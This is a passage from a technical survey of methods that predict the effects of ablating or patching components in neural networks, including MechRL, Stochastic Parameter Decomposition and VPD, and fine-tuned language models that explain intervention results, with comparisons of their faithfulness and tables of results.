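Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours, using about 600,000 forward passes. The behaviours are four variants of each of three tasks: the John and Mary sentences, completing a range of years, and documenting a Python function. The training set is therefore closer to three tasks in different wordings than to twelve separate mechanisms.

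He then applied the policy to seven new behaviours, keeping the most faithful of several attempts on each. He did this once with the policy frozen and once after a warm-start, a further 80 rounds of training on the new behaviour alone. The table compares the resulting circuits with those ACDC found when Khadka required a faithfulness of at least 0.9.

| New behaviour | Edges, frozen policy | Edges, after warm-start | Faithfulness, after warm-start | Edges, ACDC |
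|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 628 | 390 | 0.995 | 67 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 440 | 0.937 | 163 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 445 | 0.957 | 103 |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 290 | 0.920 | 108 |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | 700 | 0.943 | 155 |
| Capital cities | 753 | 650 | 0.892 | 113 (faithfulness only 0.72) |
| Multiple choice | 819 | 700 | 0.933 | 217 |

Faithfulness was already 0.997 on the pronoun task with the frozen policy. It was between 0.826 and 0.874 on the capital-cities task, the multiple-choice task and the two syllogism tasks, and the warm-start raised it to between 0.892 and 0.943.

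High faithfulness alone would be weak evidence of transfer, because the 3,000 candidates are already highly faithful before the policy removes anything. Khadka therefore trained a new policy from scratch on each behaviour, for 200 rounds instead of 80. The new policy's circuits were 1.3 to 3.3 times as large as the warm-started policy's on six of the seven behaviours. The earlier training evidently helped the policy prune on tasks beyond the original three.

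Earlier researchers had identified the important components for six of the behaviours. The frozen policy's circuits contained all of these components for four behaviours and all but one for the other two. Random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of zero.

The policy partly corrects errors in the gradient scores, at least among edges that scored well enough to be candidates. On nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared, its circuit was at least as faithful as a circuit made of the same number of top-scoring edges. Between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept were not among those top-scoring edges, and deleting these lower-scoring edges reduced faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours.

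That condition is MechRL's main limitation. MechRL uses gradient scores to discard about 29,000 of the 32,000 edges before the policy starts, and the policy can't recover an important edge that was discarded. Khadka left out induction, the well-studied behaviour of continuing a repeated sequence, because a faithful circuit would have needed about 16,000 candidates. He also tested only GPT-2 small, and larger networks have many more edges.

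ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours. Greedy selection based on the gradient scores took far less computation than either method. It needed only about 100 edges for pronouns and acronyms, but between 700 and all 3,000 for the other five new behaviours, and sometimes still fell short of the target.

The policy would also have to be applied to roughly 145 behaviours before it saved enough forward passes to make up for its training, ignoring the larger circuits. That estimate compares ACDC's average of about 6,600 passes on the seven new behaviours with about 2,500 for one application of the policy. A warm-start adds about 40,000 passes per behaviour, several times as many as ACDC's whole search, so with warm-starts the policy never saves computation. Khadka's result is that a network can learn to search for circuits and reuse the skill, and he doesn't claim that this saves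 computation.

### What has transferred so far

The evidence that a trained predictor generalises is strongest for new inputs. FastSHAP, stochastic amortisation and AT2 all give good estimates for inputs they were not trained on, but they estimate the effects of ablating parts of the input, not network components. The closest result for components is from the many-prompt version of Guided-AP, whose learned corrections helped reliably on new prompts only for the factual task.

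MechRL has transferred a search procedure to new behaviours, and *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) has transferred rankings of components. Matryoshka Attribution learns one score per component for each task. At every training step it picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, patches the others, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent to preserve the right answer. Because k varies, a single ranking can be used for circuits of any size.

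They then used the ranking from one task to choose components for another, for all pairs of tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. This worked well for some related tasks. L15H13 and L16H21, the two heads that compressed sensing found for GSM8K, ranked highly for addition, subtraction and calculating with months. Transfer worked better when the scores for the two tasks were more closely correlated. But a researcher can only compute that correlation after scoring both tasks, and then there is no need to borrow a ranking. Arora and colleagues suggest training a network to produce scores for a particular example or task, which would be an amortised predictor for components, but they leave this to future work.

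Whether a predictor can handle new components depends on how it represents them. COAR has one coefficient per component, so it can't estimate the effect of a component that was missing from its masks. MechRL describes each edge by its features and scores all edges with the same weights, so it could score an edge that was not in its training data. Khadka held out whole behaviours but did not separately test such edges.

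None of these methods has transferred to a new target network. AT2 learns separate coefficients for each model, and the largest are mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A head in one model also has no obvious counterpart in another. Tasks are easier to match across models than heads, which may be why Wang and Bagci could use the fragility of tasks in other model families to predict how compression would affect one model.

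## Learning which pieces of the weights can be ablated

The predictors described so far take the target network's components as given, usually heads, filters, neurons or edges. But the network's computations may not divide along these lines. One head may take part in several unrelated computations, or share a single computation with other heads. Even a perfect predictor of the effects of ablating heads would then describe the wrong units. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) instead learn the components and the ablation predictor together.

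### Splitting a weight matrix

A weight matrix W turns a list of input activations x into a list of outputs Wx. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) writes each matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ.

Piece c compares the input with a fixed pattern, v_c, to get a single number, then outputs another fixed pattern, u_c, multiplied by that number. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, because a network can use more patterns than it has dimensions.

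Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. For example, the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which returns its input (a, b) unchanged, can be split into one piece that copies a and another that copies b. It can also be split into a piece that outputs half the sum in both places and a piece that outputs half the difference, with opposite signs. On the input (3, 0), the first split produces (3, 0) and (0, 0), so the second piece is unnecessary. The other split produces (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), so both pieces are necessary. If most inputs have only one non-zero number, the first split allows more ablation, so SPD favours it.

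### Causal importance and the masking rule

For each input and each piece, the predictor outputs a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The multiplier m therefore lies between g and 1. SPD trains the pieces and the predictor so that the network's output stays nearly the same for every combination of r values.

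Suppose a piece adds 5 to some activation.

| | Multiplier, g = 0.2 | Contribution, g = 0.2 | Multiplier, g = 1 | Contribution, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| r = 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

If g is 0.2 and the predictor is right, we can remove any amount up to 80% of the piece without changing the output much. We can't infer what removing the rest would do, or that the piece accounts for 20% of the output. If g is 1, training never ablates the piece on that input, so the evidence that the piece is necessary is indirect. A penalty pushes every g down, so a g that stays at 1 suggests that lower values made the output worse.

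The condition applies to all pieces at once, so g differs from the effect of ablating a single piece. In the three-part network with output 4·(A or B) + C, A and B can't both have a g of 0, because some masks would remove both and the output would fall by 4. The solution with the smallest total g assigns 1 to C, 1 to either A or B, and 0 to the other. If A gets the 1, ablating A alone still doesn't change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same point about self-repair, noting that a piece can be causally important even if removing it wouldn't change the output.

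Pieces can also cancel each other. If one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both is harmless but removing only one is not. Both must therefore have a high g, although they would seem unnecessary in a test that always removed them together.

### Training the pieces and the predictor

In SPD, each piece has its own causal importance function, a very small neural network. Its only input is the number that the piece gets by comparing the activations with v_c. Together these functions form an amortised predictor. A training step works as follows:

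1. Run the target network on an input and record its output.
2. Compute g for every piece.
3. Draw the random numbers r, scale the pieces, and add them up to form new weight matrices.
4. Run the network with these matrices and measure how far its output has moved.
5. Adjust the pieces and the importance functions to reduce the total loss.

The total loss is

L = L_weights + β₁·L_all + β₂·L_layer + β₃·Σ gᵖ.

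L_weights is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces. L_all is the change in output when every matrix is masked, and L_layer is the average change when only one layer is masked at a time. The last term penalises high importances. Without it, the functions could easily avoid output errors by outputting 1 for every piece, which would rule out all ablation. The β coefficients and the power p are hyperparameters.

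If ablating a piece harms the output, the gradient through the mask raises that piece's g. An earlier method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, used gradient estimates to choose which components to keep on each input, and it trained the wrong components when those estimates were wrong. SPD avoids this by running the ablations. One random mask per training step was enough.

### Tests on toy models

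Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they largely knew. One network compresses five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so the correct decomposition has five pieces. SPD started with 20 pieces, found these five, and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing. The learned columns pointed in the same direction as the true ones (a cosine similarity of 1.000) and had 99.3% of their length. The earlier method had shrunk the columns to about 90% of their true length. SPD did equally well with 40 features in ten dimensions.

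A harder network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one per function. It split the matrix leading out of them into 50 pieces that were nearly always needed together, so they amount to one unit. The earlier method had found about 100 separate components in that second matrix. The researchers believe SPD's result is correct, but they were unsure beforehand what to expect, so this part of the test had no known answer to check the result against.

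SPD also recovered mechanisms spread over two or three layers, but those results varied with the random starting point. The penalty on importance also needed tuning, because several pieces served the same function when it was too weak, while importances fell well below 1 and the output errors grew when it was too strong.

Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to attention in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. Whether a token matters later in the text can't be determined from that token alone, so their importance functions take other tokens as input too. In a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier marker and repeat the token after it, SPD recovered the expected two-step circuit. Five of the six attention matrices needed one piece each, and the sixth needed 11.

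### Goodfire's decomposition of a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in May 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed a complete small language model. They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on general text, then split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. Only 9,972 of these had an average importance above one in a million. At each token, an average of 205 pieces had a g above zero, or about 2% of the 9,972.

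VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition) keeps SPD's masking rule but replaces the many small importance functions with a single transformer. This transformer takes as input the activations entering all 24 matrices, at later tokens as well as earlier ones. Based on the reported dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. The predictor therefore saves computation only by replacing a search through combinations of thousands of pieces, not by reducing the computation needed for a single ablation run.

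VPD also treats the part of each matrix that the pieces don't reproduce as a leftover piece with a g of 0, so training ablates it too. A further penalty on pieces that are important very often encourages VPD to split pieces that do two unrelated jobs.

### Why VPD searches for damaging masks

Half of VPD's output loss comes from random masks and half from masks chosen to do as much damage as possible. Random masks can hide large errors because the effects of many pieces mostly cancel. Suppose 100 pieces have a g of 0, and half add 0.1 to a logit while the other half subtract 0.1. Under random masks, their total effect is typically about 0.3 away from zero, but a mask that keeps every positive piece and removes every negative one shifts the logit by 5.

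VPD finds such masks by gradient ascent, changing the values of r in whichever direction increases the output error while keeping them between 0 and 1. It then trains the pieces and the importance function to keep the error low under these masks. Searching from scratch at each training step would take too much computation, so VPD carries the values over from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per step. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this search, they found permitted masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guesses.

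However, they don't want to withstand every possible mask. In the example with 100 pieces, each piece may contribute only meaningless interference, and one would still want to call the pieces unimportant. They therefore test with the same r values for every text in a batch, so that a mask must do damage on many texts at once. This is more likely to expose a systematic fault than noise on one input.

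### Whether ablations bear out the importances

The table shows the model's loss under different masks, without the leftover pieces. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces kept at each token | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces in full | 2.72 | 82.4% |
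| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Every piece scaled by its g | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing thousands of pieces and keeping about 205 per token raises the perplexity from about 15 to 19, so the importances are informative, but the removed pieces were of some use. Random masks do less harm because they leave a piece with a g of 0 at half strength on average.

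The results are much worse for masks chosen to do damage. The table shows the KL divergence from the original output as the search for a damaging mask gets longer.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For scale, Bushnaq and colleagues report that zeroing all the weight matrices gives a divergence of about 67. Some combinations of supposedly harmless ablations thus destroy most of what the model does, so the claim that one can ablate low-importance pieces in any combination is false for this model if taken literally.

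The researchers suggest, as a practical standard, that the predictions should hold for the ablations someone is likely to perform. For example, an engineer might remove the pieces that matter for biology and expect the model to behave normally on other subjects. The mask for that ablation is unlikely to match one found by 320 steps of optimisation. But the researchers also think a better decomposition could withstand much more than this one does.

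These tests mostly cover pieces with low importance. A separate experiment ablated pieces of the query matrix in the model's second layer, which helps determine where each token attends. Ablating one piece, which was important at 96.7% of tokens, greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Most of the other pieces changed average attention very little when ablated. This supports the importance of that one piece but doesn't show how well g tracks the size of ablation effects in general.

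### How this differs from predicting with fixed components

COAR is a useful comparison because it also learns from random joint ablations.

| | COAR | SPD and VPD |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The researcher chooses them in advance | Training produces them |
| Prediction | The output under a given mask | How far each piece can shrink without changing the output |
| Ways to reduce the error | Change the coefficients | Change the importances or the pieces |
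| A new input | Needs new ablations | Needs one run of the importance function |

COAR can estimate how much performance a model will lose if an engineer deletes a filter. A causal importance, g, gives only the range over which ablating a piece of the weights should have little effect, so it can't provide this estimate. But g accounts for interactions between pieces within that range, because training ablates them together.

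A learned piece can also span several heads. In the language model's second layer, one query piece and one key piece together produce attention to recent tokens in several heads. A predictor with one coefficient per head would split this mechanism across those heads.

COAR's filters are fixed, so if a prediction fails, the formula is wrong. In SPD and VPD, training can instead change the pieces until the prediction holds, so a low training error is weaker evidence about the original network.

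### Do the pieces reflect the network's own mechanisms?

The pieces and the predictor might pass the ablation test together without revealing how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues give an extreme example in which each training input has its own piece, with weights chosen to reproduce the right output. That piece has a g of 1 on its own input and 0 on all others. One more piece makes the pieces sum to the original weights. If the test always removes every unimportant piece, this lookup table passes perfectly, although it contains no information about the network's mechanism.

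They reply that the table fails once masks can keep unimportant pieces. Suppose the right output is 6 on each of three inputs, and each of three invented pieces produces 6 on all of them. The balancing piece must then produce −12. The output is 6 both with only the important piece present and with all four present, but the permitted masks can give anything from −6 to 18. Random masks would already reveal this fault, and searching for damaging masks makes such faults harder to hide.

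For the same reason, the researchers don't train on the test that keeps only the important pieces. They note that training on it would make it easy to get a nearly perfect score without capturing more of the model's computation.

To test whether VPD produces spurious pieces when more are available, the decomposition was repeated with half to four times the original number of available pieces. It used 6,500 to 7,000 each time. In transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP using a few active units from a long list, the number of units in use grew roughly in proportion to the length of the list. This is good evidence against the lookup-table failure, though VPD could still find the wrong pieces even if their number is stable.

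Another test replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders trained to preserve its final output. Some were trained to compensate for errors from earlier replaced layers, and others were trained on error-free inputs. Each kind did well under its own training conditions but badly under the other's. Transcoders trained on error-free inputs raised the loss by as little as 0.18 on such inputs, but by 2.9 to 3.5 on inputs carrying earlier errors. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under both conditions. VPD's training masks resemble both conditions, which helps explain its stability.

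Agreement between training runs is weaker. The researchers matched each piece from one run with the most similar piece from a second run that differed only in its random starting point. The average similarity was 0.28, where identical pieces score 1 and untrained pieces score 0.01. They suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a piece's importance describes its role in one decomposition, and another run may not produce a matching piece.

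Christensen and Smith describe a further risk. When the data cover only a small part of what a model does, training can use the idle pieces to build a smaller circuit that the original model never had. They reduce this risk by replacing only a random selection of layers at a time, so the pieces must also work alongside original weights. They decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. Suppressing one or two of the resulting directions in the original model lowered the probability of the right sport and left unrelated facts largely intact. Editing the original weights gives better evidence than testing the decomposed copy, but the researchers caution that the true mechanism is hard to establish even in small transformers.

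The most critical evidence comes from outside Goodfire. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one matrix in each of three larger models. They gave a language model four texts on which one piece was important and one text on which a different piece was, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For the editing test, they deleted the pieces that most affected a chosen activation feature and measured how well the change was confined to that feature. A ratio of 1 means that deleting random pieces would have confined the change equally well.

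| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, VPD (chance is 0.20) | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Odd one out, their own method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Editing ratio, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Editing ratio, their own method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

They argue that the weights alone allow too many possible decompositions, and that in a deep model a signal from the final output is too remote to determine which one to choose. Their method ties each piece to a feature of the activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. When VPD was also trained to reproduce the matrix's output, its score on Qwen-3-8B rose only from 0.22 to 0.24.

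The comparison has limits, because Cao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and Goodfire's researchers say that several VPD settings need extensive tuning for each new model. On Goodfire's own model, pieces with a g above 0.1 did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way on a similar odd-one-out test. The low scores on interpretability and editing show that VPD's success on a model with 67 million parameters has not yet carried over to models with billions, but they don't show that the importances were wrong, because both tasks are different from predicting ablations.

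## Training a language model to report the result of an intervention

The predictors described so far output numbers. Li and colleagues instead fine-tune a language model, the explainer, to describe the result of a patch in words.

### Turning patching results into questions and answers

Their training data start from CounterFact, a collection of factual sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". They make each example as follows:

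1. Give the target the prompt "Paris is the capital of", with an instruction to reply with one of five listed answers or "unknown". Record its most likely reply.
2. Run the target on a matching prompt about another subject, such as "Rome is the capital of", with the same list of answers.
3. Choose a token position and one of four blocks of layers. A block has nine layers in Qwen3-8B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B.
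4. Average the Rome run's activations at that position over the layers in the block. Write this average into each of those layers in the Paris run, and record the new reply.
5. Write a question that contains the Paris prompt, the token, the layers and the averaged activation. Write the answer in a fixed form, saying either that the output would change to "Italy" or that it would remain "France".

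The averaged activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, which the explainer can't read as text. But a language model converts every token into such a list, called an embedding, before its first layer. Li and colleagues put the activation where an embedding would go and call it a continuous token. The explainer isn't given the Rome prompt, so the activation is its only information about what the patch inserts.

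Without balancing, most patches in the data would leave the reply unchanged, while patches at a few positions would always change it. An explainer could then score well by learning which positions matter. Li and colleagues therefore kept roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged cases, and limited how many came from any one combination of token and layers.

### How often the explainers were right

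Exact match is the percentage of answers that are right about both whether the reply changes and what the reply is after the intervention. The changed-or-unchanged score covers only whether the reply changes. It is the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes, where F1 combines how often a prediction of an outcome is right with the fraction of that outcome's actual cases that the explainer finds.

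| Target | Explainer | Exact match | Changed or unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained without the activation | 59.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, no fine-tuning | 5.0 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained without the activation | 45.2 | 73.9 |
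| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, no fine-tuning | 3.2 | 31.4 |

Fine-tuning greatly improves the explanations, and each model explains itself better than the other model explains it. Even so, the best explainer gets more than a third of its answers at least partly wrong.

The changed-or-unchanged scores are limited evidence of learning, because the balancing was incomplete. In the Llama test set, patching the last token of the subject in the first eight layers changed the reply in 449 of 478 cases. By the counts that Li and colleagues publish, always predicting the most common training outcome for each kind of token and block of layers would score about 74 on the Llama target, without using the activation. The two explainers that used the activation scored 77.5 and 75.1. The exact-match results are better evidence of learning, since this rule can't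 be used to predict the new reply.

### What the explainers use

Li and colleagues also trained explainers on questions with one part missing. Leaving out the token or the layers made little difference. The prompt and the activation already reveal both, and a Llama model trained to identify the token and layers from them was right 98.7% of the time.

Leaving out the activation lowered exact match by only 4.1 points for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama. The explainers therefore get most of their accuracy from the prompt and the location of the patch. In both pairings, the model explaining itself without the activation still had a higher exact match than the other model given the activation, so the advantage of self-explanation can't come mainly from reading the activation better.

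A more likely source is the target's ordinary reply, which the explainer has to report whenever the patch leaves it unchanged. A fine-tuned copy of the target can work it out by processing the prompt much as the target does, whereas a different model has to learn where the target's replies differ from its own.

The same explanation fits a second task, in which the intervention removes part of the input. Li and colleagues added a hint, such as "Hint: The answer is B", to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The explainer had to predict how the target would reply if the hint were removed.

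| Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 |

Qwen's advantage is 25 points here but only 10 on patching. A copy of the target can predict the new reply by answering the question as if the hint weren't there. Predicting the result of a patch is harder, because no ordinary prompt produces the mixture of activations that a patch creates.

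### Privileged access or similar activations

Li and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of privileged access. By their definition, a model has privileged access if, when trained to explain its own computations, it does so more accurately than other models trained on the same task. This doesn't require anything like awareness.

A third task suggests that performance depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. The explainer describes the kind of text that activates a sparse autoencoder feature, such as "city names", and an AI judge scores how well the description matches an existing label, from 0 to 100. For features of Llama-3.1-8B, the model itself scored 76.2, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and its instruction-tuned version scored 77.1, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. For features of Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-tuned version scored much higher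 than the model itself, at 57.1 against 43.5.

Llama-3.1-70B is far larger than the target but scored only 63.9 when the layer mapping the target's activations to its own started from random values. Its score rose to 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained that layer to match the two models' activations. They also found that explainers whose activations were closer to the target's generally gave better descriptions.

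A model closely related to the target can thus explain the target's features as well as the target can, so this ability is hard to call self-knowledge. Li and colleagues didn't test closely related models on patching, so the advantage on that task could still depend on the explainer being the target itself. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B on patching would be more informative than comparing it with Qwen.

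Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even real privileged access would not establish introspection in a strong sense. A model uses its internal states to judge whether a film review is positive, but nobody regards that as introspection. They require evidence that the model represents facts about its own states, beyond using those states to produce an answer. They also found that some apparent successes don't require access to internal states. In one earlier experiment, models predicted labels computed from their own activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well.

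### Later tests of privileged access

Other work gives mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped a separate model predict that behaviour better than explanations written by other models did, even when those other models were stronger. By contrast, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a language model that can estimate its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its text is, after writing a sentence. A different model that reads the same sentence estimates the temperature just as well.

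The most direct challenge to Li and colleagues comes from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), who used the same two models. In *Would this change your answer?*, they collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to test what caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

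Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change a behaviour. Each model learned from 23,944 examples about itself, and a separate copy learned from the same number about the other model. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. They aren't sure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that the behaviours were so varied that both models were still learning how the target generally behaves, in which case an advantage would appear only with more data.

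The choice of test cases may explain some of the disagreement. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared how well a model's own activations and another model's activations predict whether the first model will answer a question correctly. When two models tend to get the same questions right, the other model's activations are a good substitute, which hides any advantage of using the model's own. On questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations predicted correctness better for facts but not for mathematics. A similar test of patching explainers would score them only on patches that affect the two targets differently.

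The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. For component interventions, the only evidence is still the patching experiment on two 8-billion-parameter models.

### Which model the explainer describes

Fine-tuning changes the explainer but not the target, so Li and colleagues use "self-explaining" loosely, for a fine-tuned copy that describes the original. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) examine in *Introspective Coupling* whether such a copy describes the original's behaviour or its own.

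They trained Qwen3-8B on how the original model's replies changed when they removed a hint or another cue from the prompt. During training, they also penalised the copy for drifting from the original's ordinary replies. Some drift remained, so the two models sometimes responded differently to removing the cue. On those cases, the copy's predictions matched its own behaviour more often than the original's:

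- 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions;
- 82% for judgements of people's conduct in personal stories;
- 63% for decisions to refuse a request.

This happened even though every training label described the original. Without the penalty, the copy drifted further and its predictions matched the original better. The coupling is useful to someone who wants a deployed model to describe itself, but it causes errors when predicting ablation effects in a fixed target, because some of the explainer's answers will be true of the copy but false of the target.

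Guo and colleagues also investigated the coupling by patching activations in the part of the prompt that the ordinary task shares with the question about removing the hint. They measured how each patch affected the copy's reply and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across layers and token positions, compared with 0.527 in a copy trained without the penalty. This suggests that the copy explains its replies using much of the same computation that produces them. The tasks all involve removing or changing text, so it's unknown whether the coupling also occurs in predictions about patched components.

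### Reports that bypass the activation

An explainer can also report an internal state accurately without using that state. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to output the activation of one of its own neurons at a given token. On ordinary text, the reports correlated strongly with the true activations. When the researchers overwrote the neuron's activation with a random value, the correlation fell to chance for most neurons in late layers, unless the token was close to the end of the prompt. The model had learned to estimate the usual activation from other information in the text.

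The remedy is to overwrite the activation during training as well and require the model to report the new value. This largely fixed the problem and also improved reports on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill transferred to new token positions but not to neurons or layers outside the training set. These models report the size of an activation rather than the effect of ablating it, but a model that predicts ablation effects for thousands of neurons could also fail on neurons or layers it wasn't trained on.

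One could easily adapt the test to patching by keeping the question the same, swapping in a different activation, and checking whether the explainer's answer changes to match the target's new reply. Explainers trained without the activation do only slightly worse, which suggests that the explainer often wouldn't need to use it.

### Learning from experiments on the same network

In August 2026, Tomaszewski introduced self-interventional learning, an approach to self-prediction that doesn't use language. The idea is that a network disables its own parts, records what happens, and learns to predict the results of experiments it hasn't run. In his main tests, however, a separate predictor made of gradient-boosted trees does the learning, and the network doesn't change. The method is therefore close to the other ablation predictors, although it is described in terms of self-knowledge.

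The target is a synthetic network with 12 input numbers and 24 components. Tomaszewski built some components to be essential, some to be redundant in pairs, some to work only in pairs, and others to matter little. The predictor learns from ablations of each component alone and of up to 56 of the 276 possible pairs. It predicts the average squared change in the network's output probability, divided by the variance of that probability in the intact network.

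Measuring more pairs reduced the predictor's average error and improved its ranking of new pairs. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects rose from 0.629 with 4 measured pairs to 0.883 with 56. In another test, shuffling the measured results among the pairs before fitting the predictor raised its error from 0.0138 to 0.0740. The predictor had evidently learned which ablations cause which effects, not just how large effects usually are.

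The predictor trained with measured pairs of ablations did worse overall than adding up the two separate effects. In a test on 20 versions of the network, the sum had an average error of 0.0039 on new pairs, compared with 0.0268 for the predictor, because most pairs don't interact. On pairs built to interact, the sum's error was 0.0538 and the predictor's was 0.0278. But a predictor trained only on single ablations had an error of 0.0208 on those pairs, so measuring pairs didn't clearly help where it should have mattered most.

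Tomaszewski also used the predictions to choose, from six pairs, the one that would do the least damage when switched off. The table gives the average regret, which is 0 for always choosing the best pair and 1 for always choosing the worst.

| Kind of choice | Trained predictor | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant pairs matter | 0.012 | 0.329 |
| Components that work only in pairs matter | 0.561 | 0.522 |
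| Ordinary choices | 0.211 | 0.006 |
| All choices | 0.261 | 0.286 |

Choosing at random gave an overall regret of 0.383. The overall difference between the predictor and the sum is not statistically significant. A researcher should use the predictor if they suspect redundancy and the sum otherwise.

He had earlier tried a related method on image classifiers, using predictions to choose which components to duplicate as protection against damage. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, damaged networks were 0.55 points more accurate with this method than with the best of the repairs tested directly. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the difference over 82 runs was 0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero. The predicted benefits still had a rank correlation of about 0.69 with the measured ones, so the predictions transferred to the larger network but gave no practical advantage.

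### How coarse the predictions are

Neither approach comes close to ranking the components of a large language model. Tomaszewski's network has 24 components, while GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads.

Li and colleagues use much larger models but divide them very coarsely. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads and about 442,000 neurons, and each of its four blocks contains 288 of the heads and about 111,000 of the neurons. For a 30-token prompt, the explainer can distinguish 120 patches, while patching every neuron separately at every token would take about 13 million. Each patch also replaces the residual stream, including what earlier layers have added to it, so its effect can't be attributed even to the heads and neurons in that block.

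The answers are also coarse. An explainer that correctly predicts the reply will remain "France" gives the same answer for a patch with no effect and for one that nearly changes the reply to "Italy". Ranking components requires a graded estimate, such as the change in the logit difference. The probability the explainer assigns to "change" might serve as one, but Li and colleagues don't test how well it tracks the size of an effect.

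These explainers don't currently save computation either. Using one requires running the target model to get the activation, then running an equally large explainer to write the answer. Exact patching requires the same first run, and its second run gives the true result. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about predicting the effects of prompt edits, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and observe the effect. They treat the task as practice for questions that no experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

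Tools that put activations into words have not yet helped predict the effects of their prompt edits. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts from Gemma-3-27B and asked it to predict the effects of edits, with or without one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. The area under the ROC curve was 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained, like the explainers of Li and colleagues, to answer questions about activations in its input. Another wrote free-form descriptions of activations, which usually mentioned both the edited text and the behaviour but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

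## Checking a predictor against real ablations

Testers check an ablation predictor's faithfulness by comparing its predictions with the measured effects of new ablations, whether the predictor is a weighted sum, a neural network or a language model. How much a good result shows depends on how different the new ablations are from those used to fit the predictor, which baselines the testers compare it with, and how they measure agreement.

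### What to hold out

The table lists the possible tests, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Held out | What the tester does | What a pass justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | Draws new masks of the same size on the same input | Predicting more random ablations of that size on that input |
| Set sizes | Ablates more or fewer components than any fitted mask did | Estimating losses at sizes nobody has measured |
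| Inputs | Uses inputs that were absent from fitting | Running the predictor over a dataset without new ablations |
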